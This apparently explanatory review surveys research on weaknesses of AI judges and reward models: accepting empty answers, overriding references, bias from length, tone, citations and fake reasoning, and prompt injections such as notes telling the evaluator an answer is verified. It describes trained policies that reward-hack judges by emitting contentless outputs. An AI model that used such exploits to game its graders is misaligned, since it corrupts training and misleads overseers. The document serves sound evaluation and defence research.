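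Here too, the judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not reveal the weakness. Zhao and colleagues graded 500 real answers by hand, and agreement with their verdicts was 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Blocking a fixed list of phrases would not have solved the problem, because GPT-4o accepted one reworded opener as a correct answer on half of the GSM8K problems.

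### What happened when the judges reasoned

The standard prompt required a bare YES or NO, so most of these judges wrote no rationale, and the high rates in the table mainly describe judges that answer immediately. The 2024 model o1, which reasons before it answers, had the lowest average rate of the general-purpose models, but it accepted one opener on 37.3% of the GSM8K problems.

Zhao and colleagues then asked four open-weight models from 2024 to reason step by step before giving a verdict. They sampled five judgments of each response and took the majority verdict. The average false positive rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 80.6% to about 69% for LLaMA3-70B and from 76.9% to about 41% for LLaMA3-8B, but it rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest rise was on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.8% of empty responses when it answered at once and 87.6% when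 it reasoned first.

The test changed reasoning and voting together, so it cannot show which caused the large rise. Voting alone probably did not, since a majority vote mostly reinforces the verdict a judge already tends to give. But this is a guess, because nobody ran the 7B model with reasoning and a single judgment.

The effect also depended on the subject. On one of the general collections, reasoning and voting cut the 72B model's rate from 51.4% to 5.3%. Oddly, reasoning helped least on GSM8K, which has the easiest mathematics, and where the model's rate rose from 87.6% to 95.5%.

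### Judges that grade their own solution

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution, instead of comparing the response with the reference as instructed. They suggest that this is why large models accept empty answers.

Take Henry's bike trip from the previous section, where the reference answer is 25 miles, and suppose the submitted answer is the single word "Solution". The judge works out that Henry rides 25 miles between his stops, sees that the reference also gives 25, and rules that the answer is correct. It has checked the reference, and the submitted answer has played no part. For a judge that always works this way,

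P(accepts an empty answer) ≈ P(its own solution matches the reference).

Such a judge should accept more empty answers on easy problems than on hard ones, and a stronger judge should accept more than a weaker one. The published rates for the four 2024 models allow a rough check. Each cell shows the rate for an immediate verdict, then the rate for reasoning with five votes.

| Judge | GSM8K (easiest) | MATH | AIME (hardest) |
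|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% → 95.5% | 78.7% → 81.0% | 54.0% → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% → 87.6% | 22.1% → 51.6% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% → 96.7% | 87.7% → 82.8% | 89.1% → 57.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 79.1% → 77.9% | 85.6% → 42.5% | 82.0% → 7.9% |

With reasoning, all four judges accepted fewer empty answers as the problems got harder, and the larger model in each family accepted more than the smaller one on every benchmark. Both patterns fit the explanation, but the immediate verdicts fit it much less well. Without reasoning, the two LLaMA models accepted empty answers about as often on olympiad problems as on grade-school arithmetic, and they are very unlikely to have solved olympiad problems without writing anything down. These models seem to have had a general tendency to accept answers, which reasoning partly replaced with a tendency to grade their own work. Even with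 reasoning, LLaMA3-70B accepted empty answers on 57.4% of AIME problems, which is probably more than it could have solved.

Zhao and colleagues' main evidence is a 2025 experiment that left the question out of the prompt, so the judge saw only the response and the reference and had nothing to solve. The rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers fell from 87.6% to 0 on GSM8K, from 54.0% to 0 on AIME and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, one of the general collections, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must also contribute to the errors there.

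This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it. The judges in this experiment had to answer without writing out a solution, so the 72B model may only have checked whether the reference looked like a plausible answer to the question. Removing the question also shortens the prompt, which may make an empty response easier to notice. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when grading mathematics, but not in general, because a judge often needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

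A more direct test would be to read the rationales and count how many contain the judge's own solution. *Variation in Verification* (2025) counts a judge as having produced its own solution if it states what is true or false about the problem, even in passing, and as having only inspected the answer if it discusses only gaps and inconsistencies in the answer's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues do not report this count for their judges. They say only that they rarely saw models other than Claude 4 Sonnet solve the question first.

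In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) used General-Verifier to reward a small policy in five training runs, and all five collapsed. About half of the 8,000 outputs in each run were wrong answers that the judge had approved. Many of the policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and General-Verifier made up the missing answer in its rationale, then approved the solution. The judge's standard prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question, which was evidently not enough to prevent this. The error came from the judge's reasoning, since a judge that writes no rationale has nowhere to write an invented answer.

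### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge that trusts its own solution over the material it is given may also make the opposite mistake and reject an answer that matches the reference because it believes the reference is wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random name from the same dataset, Joyce John II. They told the judge to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted answers that named the substitute and rejected answers that named Buffon.

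On science questions with randomly substituted reference answers, the accuracy of the 2024 model GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It should have accepted half of the answers and rejected the other half, so it did no better than chance. The judges in the study failed most often by rejecting answers that matched the substituted reference. Failures almost disappeared when the substitute was the answer the judge would have given. They were also rarer for facts that change quickly, where a model has less reason to be confident.

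Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step reduced its accuracy loss on all four datasets when the substitutes were plausible, such as Lehmann, but increased the loss on three of the four when they were random. On the science questions, the loss with random substitutes grew from 48.7 to 66.2 percentage points. Reasoning seems to give a judge more opportunity to detect that the reference is absurd and then override it.

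Lee and colleagues also tested reasoning with and without a majority vote, a comparison missing from the experiment with empty answers. Adding the vote changed the loss by no more than six points on any dataset, while reasoning changed it by up to 17.5 points. The task and model are different, but this result makes it more likely that reasoning, not voting, caused the large changes in the experiment with empty answers too.

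Models trained to reason at length did better than models only asked to reason. On the same science questions with random substitutes, the ordinary version of Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, fell to 49.3% accuracy, while its thinking version fell to 85.2%. GPT-5, also from 2025, fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. Size alone did not help, since Qwen2.5-32B lost more accuracy than Qwen2.5-7B.

A developer who supplies a reference normally wants it to determine the grade, especially when the facts have changed since the judge's training. A judge that rejects Joyce John II as a goalkeeper can be defended, because datasets contain mistakes and correcting them would sometimes be more useful than following them. But a judge that silently overrules the reference is hard to audit, because its verdicts then depend on which facts it learned in training.

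### An odd relation with size

Zhao and colleagues tested the ten empty responses on seven Qwen2.5 judges from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The false positive rate rose and fell as model size increased. It was lowest for the 0.5B model, much higher at 1.5B and 3B, low again at 7B and 14B, and high at 32B and 72B.

The smallest model's false positive rate means little, because the model rejected most answers and its agreement with GPT-4o on real answers was only 0.10. Among the models that could grade, the 14B model had the highest agreement with GPT-4o (0.92) and a low false positive rate.

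Zhao and colleagues offer a different hypothesis for each stage. The smallest model compares the text literally and rejects whatever looks different. The 1.5B and 3B models match answers on loose similarities, so they accept too much. The 7B and 14B models can compare answers precisely, and the largest models start solving the question themselves. Only the hypothesis about the largest models has any experimental support.

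Choosing a judge by size on this basis would be risky. The pattern comes from a single family of models, and in the LLaMA3 family the 8B model was almost as easily fooled as the 70B one. The 7B Qwen model's advantage also applied only to immediate verdicts. When it reasoned and voted, it accepted 40.4% of empty answers.

### Training judges to reject empty answers

As a simple repair, Zhao and colleagues propose adding 20,000 empty answers, labelled as wrong, to 160,000 training examples that the makers of Multi-sub RM had published. Each original example contained a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label marking that answer as correct or incorrect. To create the empty answers, they picked 20,000 of the questions at random, had GPT-4o mini write a worked solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, GPT-4o mini wrote that the problem requires finding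 the mode, median and average of some donations. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples. None of the added sentences matched any of the ten test responses.

In the 2025 tests, the resulting 7B judge accepted only 0.1% of empty answers on average and 2.9% in its worst case. The 32B judge accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in its worst case. Both also learned to reject punctuation and blank spaces, even though the added sentences were all in the style of reasoning openers.

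Most of the improvement in the average came from ordinary grading practice rather than from the extra examples. Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7B model and trained only on the original 160,000 examples, accepted empty answers at an average rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the model before training. The extra examples mattered most in the worst cases, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, had labelled the original examples. The models trained on its labels were far more robust than it was, presumably because the answers it labelled were real attempts, which it graded well.

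The additional examples labelled "wrong" do not seem to have made the judges too strict. The 7B version's agreement with human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM. On VerifyBench, which tests grading against references, the 7B version scored 94.5% and Multi-sub RM scored 95.0%. On the harder version, they scored 84.4% and 82.5%.

The repair might not hold in training, where a policy can try thousands of outputs until one fools the judge. Li and colleagues tested a similar repair under those conditions. They fine-tuned a judge, the 2025 model Qwen3-30B, on a mixture of correct answers, ordinary wrong answers and contentless strings labelled as wrong. They then trained a small policy on 500 MATH problems, with ten runs using the original judge and ten using the fine-tuned one.

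The original judge approved an average of 655 wrong outputs per run, out of 8,000, and the hardened judge approved 42. A few runs with very high counts raise the first average, but the medians also differ, at 168 and 40. Five of the ten runs with the original judge passed 200 false positives, the threshold for calling a run collapsed, and none with the hardened judge did. A second set of runs on GSM8K gave similar results. Over both sets, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty outputs. With the hardened judge, the policy's outputs still shrank to an average of under 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs.

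The Master-RM judges and the hardened Qwen3-30B all give an immediate yes or no. Neither study hardened a reasoning judge, one that writes a rationale, so it is unknown whether this kind of training would stop such a judge from inventing the missing answer.

### Which weakness a policy finds

A high false positive rate does not guarantee a collapse, because the policy must first write something the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions in one number, which they call exposure:

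exposure = share of the policy's answers that use the pattern × judge's false positive rate for it.

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them are a bare opener and the judge accepts half of those, the policy receives about five undeserved rewards per step. Another string that the judge always accepts, but that makes up only 0.3% of answers, brings in less than one. The opener should therefore come to dominate the policy's answers first, even though the judge rejects it half the time.

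To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a small 2024 model against seven judges. Models of this size rarely write empty answers on their own, and only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 types studied, which ranged from lone symbols to bare claims of being correct. The researchers therefore mixed varying amounts of such answers into the model's earlier training. In the 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the type it exploited first was always the one it had been exposed to most. That type had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs.

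All the exploitation happened on hard problems. Early in training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about a fifth of the policy's answers to hard problems and about two thirds of its answers to easy ones. GRPO gives more weight to a reward that few answers in a group receive, so an accepted empty answer counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one. The policy could also usually earn the same reward on an easy problem by solving it.

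One of the seven judges was a small 2025 DeepSeek model that other researchers had fine-tuned to check mathematics. It graded real answers more accurately than the original model (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a bare opener on 61% of problems, compared with 37% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but exploited the original in only one.

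### Judges from 2026

Lyu and colleagues also tested two open-weight models from 2026 with their thinking modes switched off. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly everything except one punctuation mark, which it accepted on roughly a tenth or more of the 471 mathematics problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted an opening phrase with nothing after it on 1.5% of the problems and a one-word claim of correctness on 0.4%. It never accepted any of the other 12 strings. Both models are much harder to fool than the open models of 2024.

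These low rates come from one prompt and one subject, and the prompt can matter a lot. The 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B accepted the same opener on 86% of problems in this test, but on only 24% of the MATH problems when Zhao and colleagues asked it for just a yes or no. Apparently no one has published a test of empty answers on the proprietary judges of 2026, or on any 2026 judge that reasons at length before its verdict.

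## Superficial cues and imitation reasoning

A judge that accepts an empty answer has clearly failed. Most cues appear in real answers, where failure is harder to recognize. Long answers are often more complete and answers with references are often more accurate, so a judge that prefers them may be responding to quality. To separate the effect of a cue from that of quality, researchers have a judge grade the same material with and without the cue.

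### How a paired test isolates a cue

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, describe a verdict as a function of three inputs:

verdict = f(Q, Z, C).

Q is how well each answer does the task. Z is the features of the answers that don't matter to the task, such as length and tone, and C is the text around the answers. A judge is biased if changing Z or C changes its verdict while Q stays the same. A judge that gets Q wrong, for instance by accepting 7 as the square root of 36, has made an ordinary error, which a test for bias should exclude.

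Examiners test each cue with a different edit. They test order by rearranging the answers. Ye and colleagues did this with two, three and four answers and called a judge inconsistent if any ordering changed its choice. A language model pads the worse answer to test length, rewrites an answer in an angry or cheerful voice to test tone, and adds an invented reference to test authority. To test majority opinion, examiners leave the answers unchanged and add a statement to the prompt that most people prefer the worse one.

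Zhou and colleagues started with 500 human-labelled pairs of answers for each cue. For the stylistic cues, a model removed the cue from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Because rewriting can accidentally change an answer's quality, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, compare the rewritten answers and kept only the pairs where it still agreed with the human label. In the length test, 291 of the 500 pairs remained. The filter also removes any pair on which the cue misled Gemini, so the remaining pairs may overstate how well strong judges resist the cues.

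The results also depend on the choice of measure. Zhou and colleagues report the attack success rate, though they call it something else. Most other studies report the robustness rate, which also falls when a verdict changes by chance or for the better.

### Thinking switched on and off in one model

The cleanest way to test whether reasoning helps is to run the same model with and without it. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with Qwen3-4B, a small 2025 model that can reason first or answer at once. They drew 1,000 items from RewardBench and measured how often the model's verdicts stayed the same after each edit.

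| Edit | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Worse answer lengthened | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Answers swapped | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Majority said to prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Demographic group of an answer's author stated | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Irrelevant sentence added | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Answer attributed to a named model or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |

Thinking made the judge more consistent under every edit. It also raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat items from 60.1% to 78.8%, while less than doubling the computation.

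The irrelevant sentence, about an assistant who volunteers at an animal shelter, gives a rough idea of how often any change to the prompt changes the verdict. It changed 10.8% of verdicts without thinking and 6.2% with thinking. The claim about the majority changed 13.4% and 8.2%, about 2.6 and 2.0 percentage points more.

The length test gave a similar result. On the two RewardBench categories it used, adding an irrelevant sentence left 84.3% of verdicts unchanged without thinking and 92.8% with it. When the worse answer was lengthened, the share of unchanged verdicts was 10.4 points lower without thinking and 9.4 points lower with it. These differences are approximate because the items were not identical and an irrelevant sentence is itself a cue. They suggest that thinking made this judge more stable in general but only slightly better at resisting a particular cue.

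### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared related models instead. They paired DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. They also paired Llama 3.3 with R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 that learned to reason from R1's output. The judges chose between two answers in four human-preference datasets and among ten options in four sets of factual questions.

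The study concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to majority opinion, but in two of its comparisons the reasoning model lost less accuracy. When the prompt claimed that most people favoured the worse answer, accuracy on the preference sets fell by an average of 20.5 points for the reasoning model R1 and 32.5 for V3, and by 27.8 points for the reasoning model R1-70B and 36.5 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason first, lost only 7.3 points, so the choice of model mattered more than whether it reasoned.

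On factual questions, the majority claim lowered the accuracy of R1 and V3 by only two or three points on average. A judge that can work out the answer has less reason to rely on other people's opinions. In a preference test, by contrast, the labels record what people preferred, so a true report of majority opinion would be good evidence about the label. It is reasonable for a judge to give such a report some weight, but it should not let an unsupported claim outweigh its own reading.

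Claims of authority had almost the opposite pattern. On factual questions, an invented endorsement of a wrong option lowered accuracy by 11 points for R1 and 22 for V3, but by 20 points for R1-70B and only 14 for Llama 3.3. On one of the preference sets, judges chose the worse answer less often when it carried an endorsement, and accuracy rose from 68% to 81% for R1 and from 66% to 80% for GPT-4o. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that the citation prompted the judges to check more carefully.

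R1's written reasoning suggests how the majority claim takes effect. In the examples the researchers analysed, R1 first made its own assessment, noticed that it conflicted with the majority, and then reweighed its criteria until its assessment agreed with the majority. The cue led R1 to a faulty rationale, and its verdict followed from that rationale.

Zhou and colleagues tested a wider range of judges on twelve cues. The three they single out for strong reasoning, all from 2025, had the lowest attack success rates of the judges that write text: 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.3% for o4-mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, had a rate of 35.2%. The researchers conclude that reasoning reduces bias.

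Two other results weaken that conclusion. Kimi K2 Instruct, a 2025 model not classed as a reasoning model, had a rate of 12.4%, practically the same as o4-mini's. Two scalar reward models from Skywork, which write no text, had a rate of 11.4% on the nine cues that apply to a model scoring one answer at a time. On the same nine cues, the published figures average 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% for o4-mini. General ability and good training data could explain these rankings just as well as reasoning does.

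### Phrases and arguments that imitate reasoning

Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted a phrase of hesitation, as if someone were pausing to think, between two answers. DeepSeek-R1 then chose the second answer more often. The researchers attribute this to R1's training on texts in which such phrases come before a better conclusion, which they say leads it to treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the result of reflection. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reacted in the same way, so training to reason cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suspect that the two models share training data.

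Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, built a benchmark of imitation reasoning called THEATER. They ran it on 17 models from 2024 and 2025, using 100 comparisons from each of eight datasets, four on preferences and four on facts. The simple cues are short phrases, placed between the two answers, that suggest hesitation, thought or a change of mind. The fake arguments come after both answers and support the wrong one. A shallow argument is only a claim that experts or common knowledge favour the wrong answer. A deeper one gives several steps of weak reasoning, and a fake reflection starts from the right answer and then imitates a change of mind.

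The study reports that simple cues lowered accuracy by up to 15 points. It also reports that the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same, was about 10 points higher for ordinary models than for reasoning models. But its averages for individual datasets show gaps of only 3 to 10 points. The widest gap was on Truthy-DPO, a preference dataset about truthfulness, where the rate was 65% for ordinary models and 55% for reasoning models.

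On seven of the eight datasets, however, reasoning models lost no more accuracy than ordinary ones, and across all eight they lost an average of 5.5 points, compared with 6.6 for ordinary models. If more verdicts change but accuracy falls no further, more of the changes must be from wrong to right. Random variation could produce such changes, since the researchers sampled every model's output with considerable randomness.

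The simple-cue test is hard to interpret because the wrong answer always came second. A judge that always picked the first answer would get a perfect score, and a phrase that merely pushed the judge towards the later answer would look like deception. To tell the two apart, the test would also need pairs with the right answer second, where the same push would raise accuracy.

OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, may have done that. It scored 97–99% on Truthy-DPO with the cues in place, while no other model exceeded 78%. When it was prompted to reflect on its own reasoning, its score under one cue fell from 99% to 20%. Wang, Tang and colleagues report that self-reflection lowered reasoning models' scores by up to 8 points on this dataset. The average for the other nine reasoning models under that cue stays at about 65%.

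The fake arguments make a better test because the researchers randomized the order of the answers. On chemistry questions, the ordinary models fell from 78% to about 40%, while the reasoning models fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%. On Truthy-DPO, the ordinary models fell from 65% to between 49% and 60%, and the reasoning models from 63% to between 44% and 60%. Reasoning therefore helped considerably on facts but not on preferences. These drops are approximate because the starting figures come from the test with fixed positions.

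The shallow argument did the most damage on preference questions. In one example, a user asks a chatbot for the best restaurant nearby. Answer A offers to search if the user gives a location, and answer B explains that an AI has no location. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first favored B. After a remark that experts preferred A, R1 repeated the remark in its reasoning, wrote that it needed to think for itself, and then argued that A was more helpful. Both choices are defensible, and R1 had no fact to check that could have settled the matter, whereas on a chemistry question it could have calculated the answer and ignored the experts.

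Warnings in the prompt helped where the answer could be checked. Under a hesitation cue in chemistry, they raised the reasoning models' average accuracy from 77% to 86–87%. The models scored only 76% with no cue, so the warnings seem to have made them more careful in general. On Truthy-DPO, the same warnings had almost no effect. Wang, Lou and colleagues had more success there with a prompt that named the specific bias, which raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy under a false majority claim from 50% to 68%.

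### How the designs explain the conflict

| Study | What it compared | Cues | Result for reasoning judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | One small model, thinking on and off | Length, order, majority and others | 2 to 10 points steadier |
| Wang, Lou and colleagues | Two pairs of related models | Majority, authority, order, distraction | Usually less affected, especially on facts |
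| Zhou and colleagues | Eleven text-writing judges and seven scalar models | Twelve, counting only initially correct verdicts | Among the best, but matched by models that don't reason |
| Wang, Tang and colleagues | Ten reasoning models and seven others | Imitation reasoning | 3 to 10 points less steady, with no greater loss of accuracy overall |

Only Jayarao and colleagues kept the model's weights the same. THEATER's group of reasoning models included four small and mid-sized models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, while the ordinary group included GPT-4o and a version of GPT-5, so some of the difference between the groups probably comes from who made the models and how. In a smaller test on history questions, o1-mini changed 38% of its verdicts in response to a phrase suggesting thought, while DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, changed only 9%.

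The type of cue seems to matter less than THEATER's results suggest. Zhou and colleagues also put a phrase of hesitation between the two answers, with the better answer first. The phrase overturned 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 8.5% of o4-mini's. Those rates are close to the 8.7% for Kimi K2 Instruct and well below the 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, and neither of these is a reasoning model. If reasoning models were especially vulnerable to such phrases, this test should have shown it.

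The type of task has a clearer effect. Reasoning mostly protects a judge when the judge can check the content, but much less when the verdict is a matter of taste, which is also where developers most need language-model judges.

### One confident closing sentence

The strongest evidence that written reasoning can itself create a weakness comes from *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot* (ICML 2026), which compares three reward models trained on identical critiques. One is a scalar Bradley–Terry model, one generates a score immediately, and one works through a rubric in writing before giving a score. Because the training data is the same, differences between the models are easier to attribute to how they reach their scores.

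The researchers then made six superficial changes to the same set of answers. Five lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth added a single confident sentence at the end. It raised only the reasoning model's scores, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30), and left the scalar model's scores unchanged.

An interval so far above zero is unlikely to be a fluke, even with 18 combinations of model and change. But the effect is small. If two equally good answers receive independent, normally distributed scores, each wins half the time. Raising one of them by 0.20 standard deviations increases its chance of winning to

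Φ(0.20 / √2) ≈ 56%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That would rarely matter in a single comparison. In training, where a policy receives thousands of rewards, it could be enough to make such endings more common.

Next, the researchers asked the reasoning model whether the answer was an attempt to game it. This raised the scores of manipulated answers by another 0.25 points and those of genuine answers by 0.21. A manipulated answer that had scored 8.54 now scored 8.79 and ranked above the genuine one. Most of the increase was unrelated to the manipulation, since the question raised scores for both kinds of answer. The self-check still failed, because it should have lowered the scores of manipulated answers.

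A separate classifier, built on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024 and trained on about 1,400 examples, caught 94.6% of manipulated answers while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.973. The reasoning model's own score, used as a warning signal, had an AUROC of 0.420, which is worse than guessing. However, a stock ending is easy to detect for a classifier trained to find it, and a policy could drift towards a different one.

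The study argues that the rubric justifies the score after the fact and does not determine it. The results fit that explanation but don't test it, because nobody altered the written rubric to see whether the score changed. The confident sentence may equally have influenced the rubric, which then raised the score. Only one of the six cues worked, and the study tested only one model of each kind, so it shows that reasoning can add a weakness but not that reasoning judges are weaker overall. Claims of success do affect judges in other settings, where agents' invented progress reports raise false positive rates.

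### Training a judge on misleading cues

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce this weakness through training. They had GPT-4o write wrong answers with a particular cue, such as great length or confidence, and trained judges to prefer the correct answer. The attack success rate of a judge built on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the misleading examples lowered it only to 20.7%.

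A scalar model built on the same base improved even more, from 33.3% with ordinary preference training to 12.2% with the misleading examples and a loss function suited to them. Written reasoning made a smaller difference. The text-writing judge's final rate was 14.3% when the first stage of training taught it to give verdicts without reasoning.

The judge agreed with JudgeBench's labels slightly less often when its training included the misleading examples (49.7%) than when it left them out (53.4%). The tests used the same twelve kinds of cue as the training, so the judge may be less resistant to cues it has not seen.

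### Judges from late 2026

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested more recent models, comparing 14 decision models, which return only a probability for each possible verdict, with four language-model judges: Claude Haiku 5.5 without reasoning, GPT-5.6 with and without reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Every judge was instructed not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. The study also tested a different kind of manipulation, notes addressed to the judge.

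Reasoning nearly eliminated the effect of answer order on GPT-5.6. When the answers on JudgeBench swapped places, it changed 9.7% of its verdicts without reasoning and 1.4% with reasoning. Opus 5.5 changed 2.6% of its verdicts, and Haiku 5.5 changed 29.3%.

For other cues, Subramanian used the rewritten answers published by Ye and colleagues, taking 150 pairs from each of four sets. The table gives robustness rates.

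| Edit | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6, reasoning | Opus 5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answer lengthened | 94% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Worse answer made cheerful | 91% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Worse answer cites an invented book | 69% | 67% | 71% | 69% |
| Worse answer cites an invented web address | 72% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| Better answer made sad | 21% | 21% | 31% | 42% |
| Better answer made fearful | 18% | 18% | 22% | 29% |
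| Better answer made angry | 31% | 9% | 14% | 9% |

Reasoning barely changed GPT-5.6's response to citations and helped only somewhat with tone. The decision models that Subramanian ran on these sets were at least as robust to citations as the reasoning judges, even though they generate no text.

Length still matters, despite the high figures for it. On RM-Bench, where errors are subtle, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11.3 points less accurate when the worse answer was the more elaborate one than when the better answer was. For Haiku 5.5, the difference was 19.2 points.

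In the fourth set, the edit inserts flawed reasoning into the better answer, so a good judge should change its verdict. GPT-5.6 changed its verdict 89% of the time when it judged without reasoning and 90% when it reasoned first. Opus 5.5 did so 93% of the time and Haiku 5.5 did so 97% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that the judges kept their verdicts after the length edit simply because they ignore edits.

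Opus 5.5 changed 91% of its verdicts when the better answer was rewritten in an angry tone. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 checked whether each rewrite preserved the original's content, and the robustness rates hardly changed on the pairs that passed. Subramanian concludes that the judges are biased against emotional writing. But as in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, a changed verdict need not be a mistake, since a user may reasonably prefer a calm answer to an angry one if both are correct. The judges also hardly ever rewarded a cheerful tone in the worse answer. A policy would therefore gain little from adding emotion, and an angry tone would usually lower its reward.

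Invented citations changed about 30% of verdicts, even for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. A robustness rate measures how often verdicts change but not in which direction, so this result does not show whether the citations deceived the judges. In another experiment with fake citations, 89% of the changed verdicts went against the answer with the citation. A judge that penalizes references it cannot verify will have a low robustness rate, but a developer may well want this behavior.

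It is uncertain whether Subramanian's judges changed their verdicts for the same reason. The citation was always in the worse answer, so a judge could switch away from that answer only if it had initially preferred it. Opus 5.5 chose the better answer in 89% of unaltered pairs overall. If it did equally well on the citation pairs, it could have switched away from the answer with the citation in at most 11% of them, and most of its changes must have been towards that answer. If these pairs were much harder than the rest, distrust of the citation could explain most of the changes.

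## Instructions hidden in the answer and changes to the grading prompt

A prompt injection is text addressed to the judge, such as a note inside the answer about how to grade it. It differs from superficial cues, which make an answer look better than it is.

### Why a judge can mistake an answer for an instruction

An AI judge reads its grading instructions and the answer as one sequence of tokens, so it can't tell as easily as a teacher would that a plea for full marks came from the student. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) explain in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* that models read developer instructions, user messages and tool output in a single stream, without enough separation between trusted and untrusted text. Anyone who submits an answer can exploit this by inserting instructions, and a policy in training may also produce such injections, as Liu and colleagues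 found.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides attacks on judges into those that give the judge a direct command and those that surround the answer with misleading content that distracts the judge from its task. A filter can often recognize a command by its wording, but misleading content may have no wording that identifies it.

### Three injections and their success

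In November 2026, Subramanian added three kinds of text to the wrong answer in 300 pairs. Half the pairs came from JudgeBench and half from LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which answer follows the user's instructions. The first kind was a note telling the evaluator that the answer was already verified. The second imitated a system message, the part of a prompt reserved for the developer. The third claimed that the writer had checked the answer, without addressing the judge. The table gives attack success rates.

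| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Imitated system message | Claim of having checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 42.8% | not reported |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

The prompt told every judge to ignore any instructions or claims about grading that appeared in the answers. The larger judges nearly always complied, but Qwen3.5-4B, a small model running without thinking, mostly did not. Against the larger judges, the most successful text was a plain claim that the answer had been checked, which reversed 5.0% of Haiku 5.5's correct verdicts. This claim may work better because it looks like part of the answer.

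The note to the evaluator often backfired. Haiku 5.5's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% when the wrong answer contained it. Across 300 pairs, the note changed about 45 of Haiku's verdicts from wrong to right and about 5 from right to wrong. Haiku apparently treated the note as evidence against the answer. Because the note was always in the wrong answer, a judge could gain accuracy this way without examining the content any better. The experiment cannot show how often such a judge would reject a good answer that contained a similar note.

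A developer cannot infer a judge's resistance to injections from its accuracy or size and has to test it. The gap between Qwen3.5-4B and the larger judges suggests that stronger models resist better, but the decision models in the same study, which write no text, do not consistently fit that pattern. Mercury-Decide was about as accurate as GPT-5.6 without reasoning, yet the note reversed 49.0% of its correct verdicts. DReX-Max and Clef both have 27 billion parameters, but their reversal rates were 0.0% and 17.7%. In the Kev family, the rate rose with size, from 23% at 0.8 billion parameters to 36% at 9 billion.

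The form of the question also affects how often these attacks succeed. Subramanian had the decision models answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each answer separately, instead of choosing between two answers. The note's success rate against Mercury-Decide fell from 49.0% to 19.8%, but the imitated system message's success rate against DReX-Max rose from 5.1% to 21.7%.

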